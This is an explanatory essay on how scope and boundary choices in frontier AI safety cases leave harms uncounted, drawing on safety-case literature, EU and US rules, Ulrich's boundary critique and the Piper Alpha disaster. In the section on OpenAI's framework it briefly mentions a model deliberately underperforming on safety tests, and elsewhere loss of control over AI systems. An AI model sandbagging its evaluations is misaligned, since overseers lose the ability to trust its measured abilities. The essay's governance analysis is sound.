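# Boundary choices in AI safety cases and the harms they leave out

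## What a safety case is and how its scope is set

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for reactors, oil platforms and railways, usually to satisfy a regulator. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since about 2024, AI companies and government institutes have been using the method for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

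No safety case covers everything. Its authors set the scope by choosing which version of the system, group of users, period and harms to cover. Each choice is a boundary judgment, a decision (stated or not) about which facts and concerns are relevant to the claim. A reader who checks only the reasoning within the scope may find no flaws and still learn nothing about a harm that falls outside it.

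### The four parts

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For example, a hospital might want to put a chatbot on its website to answer patients' questions about preparing for day surgery.

The objective, or top claim, is what the hospital has to show, for example that the chatbot will contribute to less than one serious injury a year. The argument gives the reasons for believing this, which here are that the chatbot answers only from leaflets the surgeons have approved and passes any question about symptoms to a nurse. The evidence supports each of these reasons, for instance with a trial in which nurses marked the chatbot's answers to 5,000 past questions. The scope sets the conditions under which all of this holds. It covers adults with an operation booked, writing in English between 8 a.m.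 and 6 p.m., when a nurse is on duty, and it applies only to the current version of the model, for one year.

The trial provides no evidence about the answer a parent gets when writing at midnight about a child's operation, or about answers given after the vendor replaces the model in month four.

The hospital bears the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues assume a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise, and they want the claim to be about outcomes. "We ran the best available tests" cannot serve as the objective because it describes a process.

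They are also fairly exact about what the scope should include. It should specify the system and its deployment context, meaning who will use it, where, with what tools and under what oversight. It should state which later changes the case covers and which require a new one. It should also list the remaining restrictions, including a validity period, any assumptions about safeguards, and uses the case does not cover (one of their examples is medical diagnosis). In their sketch for a frontier model, anyone with a free account can use the system. The case covers a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, plus further training using about a tenth of the original compute. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

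A hospital can more or less list who will use its chatbot and for what, but the developer of the underlying model cannot. Buhl and colleagues call it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a system on open-ended general release. They see two possible solutions, narrower safety cases for particular applications or much better assessment methods, and note that developers have a commercial interest in the wider scope.

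*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing guidance and finds that it tells organisations to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and anyone the system may affect as well as its users. The list in one standard for self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. The guidance mostly lacks a method for setting the boundary of an assessment when several firms each supply part of a system. The model's developer, the chatbot's vendor and the hospital could each write a careful assessment and assume that someone else is responsible for the connections between their products. Ziosi and colleagues warn of blind spots at these connections.

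### Safety cases, risk assessments and where people use them

A risk assessment estimates what harm could occur, how likely it is and how bad it would be. It may be a page long. The hospital's might list "wrong advice on fasting: unlikely, serious" without any argument that the total risk is acceptable. A safety case needs such estimates and must also support a conclusion with them, which is why Feakins and colleagues describe risk management as underpinning a safety case.

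Safety cases have been used longest in industries where a regulator must approve one before licensing a facility. Buhl and colleagues name nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemical installations, and rail. Defence uses them too, and *Safety cases at AISI*, a 2024 research plan from the British government's AI Security Institute, takes its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56. Risk assessments are far more widespread, with standards for areas ranging from medical devices to general company management. Both are newer in AI, where safety cases remain mostly voluntary.

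Established industries have long used safety cases, but Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work. Practitioners mostly think they do, while some critics argue that the documents give false assurance. AI developers have adopted only part of the practice. In the established industries, a safety case begins with the design and stays in use until decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues complain that the AI versions concentrate on the moment of release, and compare this to calling an aircraft safe because it did not crash in testing. The complaint is partly about scope, since choices made during training then fall outside the argument. In 2024, the AI Security Institute thought that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day, and set out to publish sketches.

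Most public safety reasoning about frontier models now appears under company policies. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, as a "voluntary framework". Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the publicly deployed models, and some internal ones, as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all had their own frameworks when the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared them in November 2025. A scope that a company chose for itself can also end up in law. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these policies served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

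In the EU, the duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most advanced models, whose failure could do large-scale harm. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Providers may follow a voluntary Code of Practice to comply. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before they put it on the market and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to BCLP, another law firm.

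The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to these models, not to AI systems, so it does not cover the hospital's chatbot as a product. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems might cover the chatbot, depending on how the hospital uses it. But legislators have postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

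Three US states have passed frontier AI laws. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer sets the capability thresholds in its framework, but the act defines how much harm counts as catastrophic. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours rather than 15 days, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Moses (2026) noted in November, in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, that California has no compulsory audit and no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. A developer there must disclose a risk assessment but does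 not have to persuade anyone that the model is safe enough.

### How scope enters the arithmetic

Safety engineers usually express risk as likelihood multiplied by severity. To get the risk of a whole system, they list the scenarios, multiply for each and add up. If S is the set of scenarios inside the scope, p the yearly likelihood of a scenario and h its harm, then:

counted risk = sum of (p × h) over every scenario in S

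A scenario outside S adds zero. Nobody has to estimate its harm at zero for this to happen; it simply never enters the sum.

Suppose a company sells an AI system that gives financial advice, and someone with perfect knowledge has drawn up the following table. The numbers are invented, the units of harm are arbitrary, and the likelihoods are averages over the years the product stays in use.

| Scenario | Likelihood per year | Harm if it happens | Expected yearly harm | Inside "customers, first year"? |
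|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers lose money on bad advice | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| Contractors who review the system's output come to harm | 1 in 20 | 60 | 3 | No |
| After two years, staff have lost the skill to catch its errors | 1 in 50 | 300 | 6 | No |
| Fraudsters turn it on people who never use the system | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | No |
| Total | | | 20 | 1 counted |

The company counts 1 unit of risk out of 20 when the scope is "customers, first year". If it tolerates up to 2 units a year, the product passes. Adding the contractors raises the counted risk to 4, so the product fails, even though the underlying estimates haven't changed.

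Scope also affects which remedies look worthwhile. Suppose the company ends the harm to customers by handing every difficult query to the contractors, whose expected harm rises from 3 to 5. Counted risk falls from 1 to 0, but the total rises from 20 to 21.

The table favors a wide scope more than real life would, because it gives a reliable number for every row. Estimates tend to become less reliable further from the product and its customers. If the true likelihood of the fraud scenario were 1 in 1,000, its expected harm would drop from 10 to 1 and the total from 20 to 11. The narrow scope would still miss most of the risk, but the amount missed would be much smaller. Adding the rows also assumes that the scenarios do not trigger one another.

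Regulators in older industries do use such numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures preventing continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Even that figure has a limited scope, since it excludes harms such as aircraft noise over a neighbourhood.

AI companies seldom calculate risk. They mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds stand in for risk without measuring likelihood or severity. Scope still has much the same effect. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer argues that a model is safe because it crosses none of the red lines on a list. A dangerous ability missing from the list is not tested, so it does not affect the verdict.

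The choice of baseline can also leave harm out of an assessment. Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with, for example, a competitor's model or their own last one. Ziosi and colleagues note that if every developer measures against the others, total risk can rise without appearing in anyone's assessment. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by committing the company to analysing the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, even when it also argues from marginal risk.

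### Stated and silent exclusions

A stated exclusion is a harm, setting or group that a document names and does not cover. For example, Anthropic writes in its policy that catastrophic risks "are not the only risks we consider important" and refers readers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns. A more specific exclusion dates from May 2025, when Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders, according to the version history it keeps online (Anthropic, 2026). Outsiders may think this was a bad decision, but they can at least find it and ask whether any other document deals with insiders.

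A silent exclusion is a harm, setting or group that a safety case leaves out without saying so. Suppose the hospital pays for its chatbot by moving two nurses off the telephone line. Patients without internet access now wait longer for advice, and some of them arrive for surgery having eaten breakfast. The safety case covers only people who use the chatbot. It leaves out the callers because nobody writing it thought of them.

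Both kinds add zero to the sum. The practical difference is that rereading the safety case will not reveal the patients on the telephone line. Someone with a different list has to identify them, perhaps the nurse who still answers the calls.

People who think about safety disagree about how to set a safety case's scope. Boundary critique, the central method of Swiss social scientist Werner Ulrich's critical systems heuristics (a framework of twelve questions), treats any scope as a value judgment that the people affected should be able to contest. Defenders of a narrow scope hold that a safety claim should cover only what its authors can specify and test. Others want analysts to start by listing unacceptable losses, then work back to whatever could cause them, inside or outside the product.

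## Boundary critique: scope as a value judgment open to those affected

A hospital can shorten its waiting list by sending surgical patients home a day earlier. That is an improvement by the hospital's own measure, but if relatives then take unpaid leave to change dressings and district nurses fall behind with their other patients, the improvement may exist only inside the hospital. Systems theorists call this suboptimisation, where one part does better at the expense of the whole. Ulrich infers in *A Mini-Primer of Critical Systems Heuristics* that anyone who calls a change an improvement has already judged what the relevant whole is.

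C. West Churchman, the American systems theorist who taught Ulrich, wanted planners to keep "sweeping in" more of the world. In the hospital's case, they would add the relatives, then the relatives' employers, then the council that pays the nurses. Churchman knew that planners can never finish this process. In a 1968 passage, which Belshaw quotes in the course notes *TB871*, he says that a planner who believes a model contains every objective forgets "his own inability really to understand all aspects of the system".

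That leaves planners with a standard they need but cannot meet. Ulrich worked with Churchman at Berkeley between 1976 and 1980 and offered an answer in *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). He argued that since nobody can justify a practical claim completely, we should judge a claim by how openly its author treats the gaps in its justification. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) explain in *Critical Systems Heuristics* how this differs from Churchman's approach. For Ulrich, the best systems thinker is the one who is most open about where they drew the boundary, whereas a test based on sweeping in would favor whoever took on the biggest problem.

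Ulrich (1993) warns in *Some difficulties of ecological thinking, considered from a critical systems perspective* that people who believe they have a comprehensive view end up claiming superior knowledge they do not have. He thought the environmental movement did not always recognize this risk. Boundary critique therefore does not call for the widest possible scope. On Ulrich's view, a narrow safety case that admits its limits is better than a broad one whose writers think they have covered everything.

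### Facts, values and boundaries

Ulrich calls every claim "partial" in two senses. A claim covers only some of the considerations that might matter, and it serves some people better than others. The two senses are connected because when people act on a claim, those it left out may have to live with the results.

Suppose a council judges a new ring road by drivers' journey times. A councillor who learns how fuel use affects the climate may stop accepting speed as the measure of a good road. Emissions then become a relevant fact, and the boundary widens to include people who live far from the city. The change could also start with the boundary. If the council decides to count cyclists, accident figures it had ignored become relevant, and safety may start to outweigh speed. Or the change could start with a fact, such as a doctor's report that asthma has risen in the streets beside the road.

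Ulrich (2001), in *A Mini-Primer of Boundary Critique*, calls this the "eternal triangle" of facts, values and boundary judgments, and recommends examining each in light of the other two. This helps explain why two competent people can disagree about the ring road without either having made a mistake. One is talking about drivers and the other about everyone who breathes the air, so more data on journey times will not resolve their disagreement.

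Ulrich takes the idea further in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* (2005). He holds that an author who mentions a concern but mishandles it, through ignorance or an error in reasoning, has still excluded it. This usefully prevents anyone from getting credit for a token mention, but it blurs the distinction between excluded and underestimated scenarios. Safety engineers need that distinction because an underestimated scenario at least adds a number that readers can see and correct.

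### The twelve questions

Ulrich finds the boundary judgments behind a claim by asking where its motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy come from. For each of the four, he asks about a group of people, what concerns them and what makes that concern hard to satisfy. The table gives his questions in plain words, with "the project" meaning the plan or system somebody is defending.

| Source | Ulrich's category | What is the case? | What ought to be the case? |
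|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Beneficiary | Whose interests does the project serve? | Whose interests should it serve? |
| Motivation | 2. Purpose | What does the project bring about? | What should it bring about? |
| Motivation | 3. Measure of improvement | How do people judge whether things have got better overall? | How should they judge it? |
| Power | 4. Decision-maker | Who can change the measure of improvement? | Who should be able to change it? |
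| Power | 5. Resources | Which conditions of success does the decision-maker control? | Which should the decision-maker control? |
| Power | 6. Decision environment | Which conditions are beyond the decision-maker's control? | Which should stay beyond it? |
| Knowledge | 7. Expert | Who provides knowledge and experience? | Who should provide them? |
| Knowledge | 8. Expertise | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What should count? |
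| Knowledge | 9. Guarantor | What do the people in charge rely on as assurance of success? | What should they rely on? |
| Legitimacy | 10. Witness | Who speaks for people who bear the effects but take no part? | Who should speak for them? |
| Legitimacy | 11. Emancipation | What chance do those people have to reject the project's assumptions? | What chance should they have? |
| Legitimacy | 12. Worldview | Whose idea of improvement prevails, and how do people reconcile it with others? | Whose should prevail, and how should they reconcile it with others? |

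The questions on motivation, power and knowledge concern the involved, the people who take part in the decision. The legitimacy questions concern the affected, who bear its consequences, and especially those who have no say. One person can be both, like a plant manager who lives downwind of the plant. Ulrich also counts future generations and non-human nature among the affected. They can't attend meetings, which is one reason he asks for a witness.

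Ulrich defines the decision-maker as whoever can change the measure of improvement, who may not be the person who signs the documents. Ulrich and Reynolds also want certain things, including expert knowledge, to stay outside the decision-maker's control so that somebody can stop a scheme that has gone wrong. They warn of false guarantors, such as a specialist whose knowledge is real but incomplete, or an authority who will not admit uncertainty.

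People can start with whichever question seems easiest, but they should expect to revisit their answers, because the answers depend on one another. If a project turns out to serve different people than intended, its measure of success may have to change, along with the resources and expertise it needs.

### What a gap between "is" and "ought" shows

Ulrich advises asking every question in both an "is" and an "ought" form. The "is" answers describe the boundaries now in use, and the "ought" answers describe the boundaries the respondent would defend. Ulrich and Reynolds find that groups often do better if they begin with "ought", because people find it easier to share hopes than to analyze a situation, and because this makes their standard of judgment explicit before they apply it.

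A gap between the answers points to an unsettled boundary issue but does not show which answer has to change. The project may be failing people it should serve, the "ought" may be unrealistic, or two groups may want different things.

Reynolds used the comparison in Botswana in the 1990s to evaluate three projects that promised to involve rural people in planning the use of land and wildlife. He first wrote down his own "ought" answers, which were that the projects should benefit the rural poor, future generations and nature, and that the people who used the communal land should make the decisions. He then gathered "is" answers in interviews and conversations with 78 people connected to the projects. The immediate beneficiaries were government departments, and the decision-makers were foreign donors.

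One of the projects trained local officials to get villagers more involved, and its measures of success were high participation and the number of self-help schemes. Reynolds asked whether this would reduce poverty. A large body of data suggested that rural poverty was associated with the fencing of communal land, a policy dating from the mid-1970s that could take away villagers' grazing however much they participated.

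Reynolds set the standard for this evaluation himself, drawing mainly on background reading and some earlier familiarity with the country. An evaluator who trusted private ownership more would have found different gaps. Reynolds declared his standpoint at the start of each report and invited his interviewees to comment, as Ulrich's approach demands. He and Ulrich report considerable feedback and a seminar with more than 50 participants, but they do not report that anyone's access to land improved.

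### Three of the questions at a chemical plant

Suppose a company wants to build a solvent plant beside a river. Its risk assessment covers fires and sudden toxic releases over 20 years, and counts the 500 registered residents within two kilometres. The company calculates that each resident's annual chance of dying in an accident is below one in a million. It concludes that the plant is safe and its 300 jobs will improve the district.

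The current measure of improvement is jobs, provided that accidental deaths stay under the limit. A farmer who irrigates from the river 15 kilometres downstream thinks the measure should also include slow leaks. If the company accepts this, it needs to know how solvent moves through groundwater, which no study of fires and sudden releases would have shown. Changing the measure therefore makes a new fact relevant and extends the boundary by 15 kilometres.

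As its guarantor, the company relies on the record of a sister plant that has run for nine years without a serious accident. The record is genuine, but the sister plant is in a desert, so its record provides no assurance about floods. Residents think the company should rely on an inspector whom it does not employ and cannot dismiss. The gap between the two views is partly technical, since somebody has to study flooding, and partly about who deserves trust.

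The next question is who acts as witness for people outside the decision. The town council speaks for registered residents, but nobody speaks for the 400 fruit pickers who live in caravans near the site every September. They are not on the register that the company used for its figures. Counting them doesn't change each resident's risk, but it raises the number of people a September release would reach from 500 to 900. It also reopens the question of the guarantor, because the emergency plan relies on leaflets in a language that many of the pickers cannot read.

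None of this settles whether the company should build the plant. The company might pay for a flood study and warn the pickers in their own languages, yet decide that it cannot model slow leaks reliably. If it then states on the first page that the assessment does not cover the river, the farmer is no safer, but now has a written exclusion to take to the planning authority.

### How a lay person can challenge an expert

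The farmer cannot check the company's accident calculations, but Ulrich argues that this need not matter. Specialists are trained to make those calculations, but their training doesn't determine whether to count accidents and ignore slow leaks, or whether 20 years is long enough. When an expert presents those choices as part of the science, anyone can point out that they are choices, and only has to show that a reasonable alternative exists.

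The farmer can make the company explain itself by asking how it decided to leave the river out. If the farmer instead asserts that the plant will poison the river, the company can demand evidence that the farmer does not have. Ulrich gives the example of a plan to bring a new farming method to a poor region of Guyana. A villager can challenge the plan without predicting the harvest, by asking who will have the means and skills to adopt the method and whether the plan will serve only them.

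A reader of Ulrich's *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (2022) recalls another of his examples, in which an engineer tells the inhabitants of a valley that a dam will benefit them all economically. Somebody asks how the engineer knows who will get the money. The engineer knows about dams but has only assumed how people will share the proceeds. In *Emancipatory boundary critique*, Pohl (2020) concludes that an expert is as much a lay person as anybody else when making such assumptions, and that those who have to bear the consequences should decide.

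The argument shows convincingly that the expert has made a choice, but it cannot show that the choice was bad. Suppose a chemist replies that this particular solvent breaks down within hours and could never reach the farm. If that is true, the company had a good reason to leave the farm out, and the farmer needed a chemist to find this out. Ulrich and Reynolds accept that working out consequences may take careful inquiry and professional help. Experts and lay people are therefore equally entitled to raise a harm and to judge whether it is acceptable, but whether the harm would happen is still a matter for evidence.

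### People and issues at the margin

The fruit pickers are left out even though the company's managers drive past their caravans. In *Systemic Intervention* (2000), Gerald Midgley, a systems researcher at the University of Hull, adds to Ulrich's method by explaining how people end up in this position. When one party draws a narrow boundary around a problem and another draws a wider one, whoever and whatever falls between the two becomes marginal.

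At the plant, the company's boundary includes only registered residents, while a local health officer might include everyone who spends time nearby. The pickers are inside the wider boundary but outside the company's. They might get a sentence in an appendix, or an invitation to a meeting held after the decision. Naming a group doesn't guarantee that anyone will weigh its interests, so a safety case could list the pickers as an exclusion without improving their position. Midgley focuses on the conflict between the two boundaries and on who gains if the narrower one prevails.

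Midgley applied boundary critique with Isaac Munlo and Mandy Brown in a project on housing services for older people, which the Joseph Rowntree Foundation supported. They first examined their remit, then worked in two phases. They identified problems in the first phase and used the results to design methods for the second, in which they planned improvements and how organisations would deliver them. A team that accepts its remit without question and chooses methods to fit it decides in advance whose problems it will consider.

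### Uses in software work

Software developers face a similar problem in requirements engineering, which establishes what a system must do and for whom. Becker, in *Critical Systems Thinking and Design*, describes combining a standard requirements method with repeated rounds of Ulrich's questions. Becker worries less about a system's visible scope than about judgments that usually go unspoken, such as who can speak on an issue and what counts as valid knowledge about it. Becker, who is enthusiastic about the questions, found them "very powerful" but gives no figures.

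Ulrich and Reynolds give a fuller account of a software project they both took part in. Over 18 months, a team in Europe and Guyana tried to link a mapping program with a program for recording discussions, so that the Makushi, an indigenous people in the Rupununi wetlands, could take part in decisions about their land. The team built templates based on the twelve questions. Ulrich and Reynolds credit the questions with shifting attention from technical problems to whose views and concerns would shape the maps.

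They admit that the project set out to produce the electronic tools promised to its sponsor before anyone had explored what the Makushi needed, and that it underestimated how much local help and internet access they would require. Two experts in boundary critique had joined a project with a badly drawn boundary, and the questions helped them describe the mistake afterwards. This is some evidence that the questions are useful for diagnosing such mistakes, but it also gives reason to doubt that knowing the questions prevents them.

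Wong (2022), in *Boundary Critique*, reports that boundary critique is increasingly used in technology and lists several examples, including a 2019 study by McCord and Becker that applies Ulrich's method to Sidewalk, a smart-city project in Toronto. The accounts by Becker and by Ulrich and Reynolds show that people can apply Ulrich's questions to software. Neither counts how many harms the questions exposed that an ordinary requirements review would have missed.

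### Objections and replies

One worry is that the questioning never ends. Ulrich himself notes that choosing whom to consult about a boundary is another boundary judgment, open to the same critique. Revising one answer can also call the other eleven into question. A safety team with a deadline could reasonably ask when it can stop.

Ulrich answers that boundary critique has to go on forever only for someone who hopes to include everything. People who use his method need to state their boundaries and stay willing to move them, but they do not need to get them right at the outset. When a reader mentioned limits of time and money, he replied that evaluators often use them as an excuse for not examining their value judgments.

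This removes the demand for completeness but provides no rule for when to stop. One team could spend an afternoon on the questions and another a year, and both could disclose their limits in good faith. A team also cannot disclose a limit it has not noticed, although the questions make it more likely that somebody will think of the fruit pickers.

The wording is a more practical problem. A worried resident would not use terms like "guarantor" and "decision environment", and lay people should be able to use a method meant for them without someone to explain it. One former student, who had used the questions for a master's project at the Open University, told Ulrich that her interviewees valued the idea but that the questions were wordy and inaccessible to the people who most need to question experts. Wong, a supporter, calls Ulrich "a difficult writer to read" even in short form.

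In a field test in Guyana, Ulrich and Reynolds found that participants understood the questions in quite different ways. Participants understood them better once the team tied them to a definite purpose, such as describing a vision for the wetlands, but relatively few of the 18 respondents still answered the questions about legitimacy. English was a second language for most of them, and in their culture legitimacy rests with the village elders, so people do not readily challenge it. This is a serious difficulty because the legitimacy questions matter most to the people affected.

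Ulrich told the former student that the questions are as long as they have to be, and that most people manage with the short versions once they understand the intent. He also advises users to translate the terms into ordinary language. Reynolds did this for researchers in international development, reducing the four groups of questions to who gets what, who owns what, who does what and who gets affected. A resident could ask these at a public meeting without training. They are less precise than Ulrich's questions, and they omit his useful question about what the people in charge are relying on as a guarantee.

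A company can also ignore a clear question. Ulrich designed what he calls the emancipatory use of boundary critique for this situation. Those affected show publicly that a claim depends on undeclared choices, so that it no longer seems objective, instead of hoping that the powerful will examine themselves. In a comment on his 2022 article, a reader pressed him about organisations that find it cheaper to do nothing. Ulrich conceded that such organisations tend to listen only when inaction hurts them. He accepted public shaming as "not nice but effective", and as second best to argument.

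That concession is realistic, but it means that the questions have no force of their own. Boundary critique gives people without expertise a better argument but does not get them a hearing. A newspaper has to print the farmer's challenge, or a court or regulator has to take it up.

Ulrich writes that no theory can identify the right boundaries, so choosing among them is a matter of legitimacy rather than validity. He thinks boundary critique can only lay open the options and their consequences, and that democratic institutions should then decide. This answers critics who suspect him of replacing the engineers' judgment with his own. It also means that the value of disclosure depends on who receives it. If the solvent company admits that it left out the river, a planning authority can refuse permission. But when an AI developer writes its own safety framework and decides for itself whether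 to release a model, readers may learn exactly which harms the framework leaves out and still have no say in whether that is acceptable.

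## The argument for a tightly drawn scope

Defenders of a narrow scope often share the worry that outsiders have no say over a safety case, but they reply that a claim nobody can check makes this problem worse. A critic can repeat the work and show that the company was wrong if the company states exactly which system, setting and harm it assessed, but not if it says only "this model is safe".

### What a test can show

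Suppose the nurses who marked the hospital chatbot's answers to 5,000 past questions found no dangerous ones. Statisticians can then say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of dangerous answers is below roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked. Here that is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06 percent. If patients ask 20,000 questions in a year, the hospital can expect no more than about 12 dangerous answers.

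The calculation depends on the scope. It assumes that the hospital will use the version it tested, that future patients will ask similar questions, and that the nurses agreed what "dangerous" meant before they started marking. Without those limits, nobody can say which 5,000 questions would be a fair sample. A harmful answer also can't refute a claim as broad as "this model is safe", because the company can reply that it meant something else by "safe".

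Specifying the harm precisely makes a safety argument easier to criticise, but the claim can still be impossible to test directly. In their sketch of a safety case for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues limit the yearly chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people to one in ten million. No trial could confirm such a figure directly. The developer must instead show that the model crosses none of its red lines, and the choice of red lines rests largely on expert judgment.

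Developers may also choose which risks to assess based on what they know how to measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for tracking a risk closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this covers only specific, named and measurable failures. OpenAI partly addresses this with a second list of "research categories" for dangers it cannot yet measure well, such as a model deliberately underperforming on safety tests. But a slow harm that people could in principle repair fails the fifth condition even if it can be measured well.

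### Worst outcomes first

Safety work takes money and expert time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Defenders of a narrow scope argue that a company that gave every possible harm the same scrutiny would do all of it badly, so the worst outcomes should come first. OpenAI justifies its high bar this way, saying it should bring the most severe risks attention "commensurate with their magnitude".

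Anthropic (2026) makes a similar argument in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments. The framework would limit developers' new legal duties to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic chose these because it thinks frontier AI could plausibly soon enable severe, hard-to-reverse harm in each. It expects the list to change. In its own scaling policy, Anthropic says it would rather keep the policy focused on central measures against catastrophe than expand it to cover every obligation.

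This is a good argument for working on some harms before others. It is a weaker argument for leaving some out, because the size of a harm doesn't determine how much a week's work would reduce it. A team might spend a month on a catastrophe it has no idea how to prevent when the same month would have fixed several smaller problems.

Companies that prioritize the most severe risks can still disagree about which harms to include, as OpenAI and Google have over persuasion. OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating persuasion, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also restricted to severe risks, but it includes harmful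 manipulation and sets a capability level for it.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. This document, written for regulators, brought manipulation back into scope while OpenAI's main framework still left it out. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risk categories, but it describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Manipulation may be hard to measure, as OpenAI's position would suggest, or 13 months outside the main framework may have slowed the work. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the main framework.

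### Who answers for what

The developer of the model behind the hospital's chatbot decides how to train the model and who gets access to it. The hospital decides which patients may use the chatbot and whether a nurse is on duty. Neither can stockpile vaccines or protect the power grid. On this view, a safety case should cover only what its author controls, because nobody can sensibly make promises about things they don't control.

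Buhl and colleagues favour making developers responsible for identifying adequate safety practices, because developers know most about their systems. Anthropic wants governments, industry and civil society to share the work of making society more resilient to biological and cyber attacks, regardless of where the attackers got their capability. Anthropic wants this work to start before a crisis because disease surveillance and emergency stockpiles take years to build.

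Anthropic also used this reasoning to change its own commitments. Its earlier policy promised to bring the absolute risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

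That may be right about the total risk, but it relies on a loose idea of control. Anthropic controls whether it releases a model, even though it does not control its competitors. OpenAI can decide not to sell a more persuasive system, although that alone would not protect an election. A developer that answers for what it controls has to answer for those decisions, including their foreseeable effects when other people use the system.

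Dividing responsibility also works only if every harm is someone's responsibility. Anthropic's proposals deal with part of this problem. Under them, a federal law on catastrophic risk would not displace state law on other matters, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. The narrow federal duty would then be a minimum, and courts and states could still act on harms outside it.

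### Piper Alpha

The best-known evidence for safety cases comes from the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, workers on the oil platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate escaped and exploded. The platform's firewalls could resist fire but not a blast, and two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline system while Piper Alpha burned.

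Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. His 1990 report made 106 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. Cullen found that the operator, Occidental, had not followed its own system for handing over unfinished maintenance, and that government inspections had been too superficial to reveal this. Under the old approach, an operator could follow detailed rules without examining how its whole platform might fail. Cullen wanted each operator to examine this itself and defend its analysis to a regulator.

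The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put this into law. By the end of November 1995, every installation in British waters needed a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted. The operator had to show that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable.

The scope centred on major accidents such as fires, explosions and structural collapse, and left falls and crushed fingers to general health and safety law. It largely excluded environmental harm until new regulations in 2015. Within those limits, though, the operator had to consider the whole installation, including its management and means of escape. A flawless safety case for the pump alone could still have missed the neighbouring platforms, so Piper Alpha supports a defined scope more clearly than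 a small one.

### What the offshore record can prove

No British installation has had a disaster on that scale since. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because such disasters were always rare. Suppose that, without the regulations, one would have happened every 25 years on average. The chance of having none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would then be about 26 percent. If the regulations had halved the risk, the chance would be about 51 percent. The clear record is only about twice as likely if the regulations halved the risk, so it should shift a sceptic's opinion only modestly.

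Leaks of oil and gas are more informative because they are more common, and operators have reported fewer of them since the mid-1990s. But much else changed over the same period. Regulations in 1989 required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines and gave workers elected safety representatives. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive in 1991. Later, production declined and the industry ran its own campaigns against leaks. Any of these could account for part of the fall.

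The count also depends on what it includes. In 2009 a helicopter bringing workers back from a platform crashed off Peterhead and killed all 16 people on board. Flights are mainly the aviation regulator's responsibility, so the crash is weak evidence of whether platform safety cases work, but it matters a good deal when judging whether offshore work has become safe.

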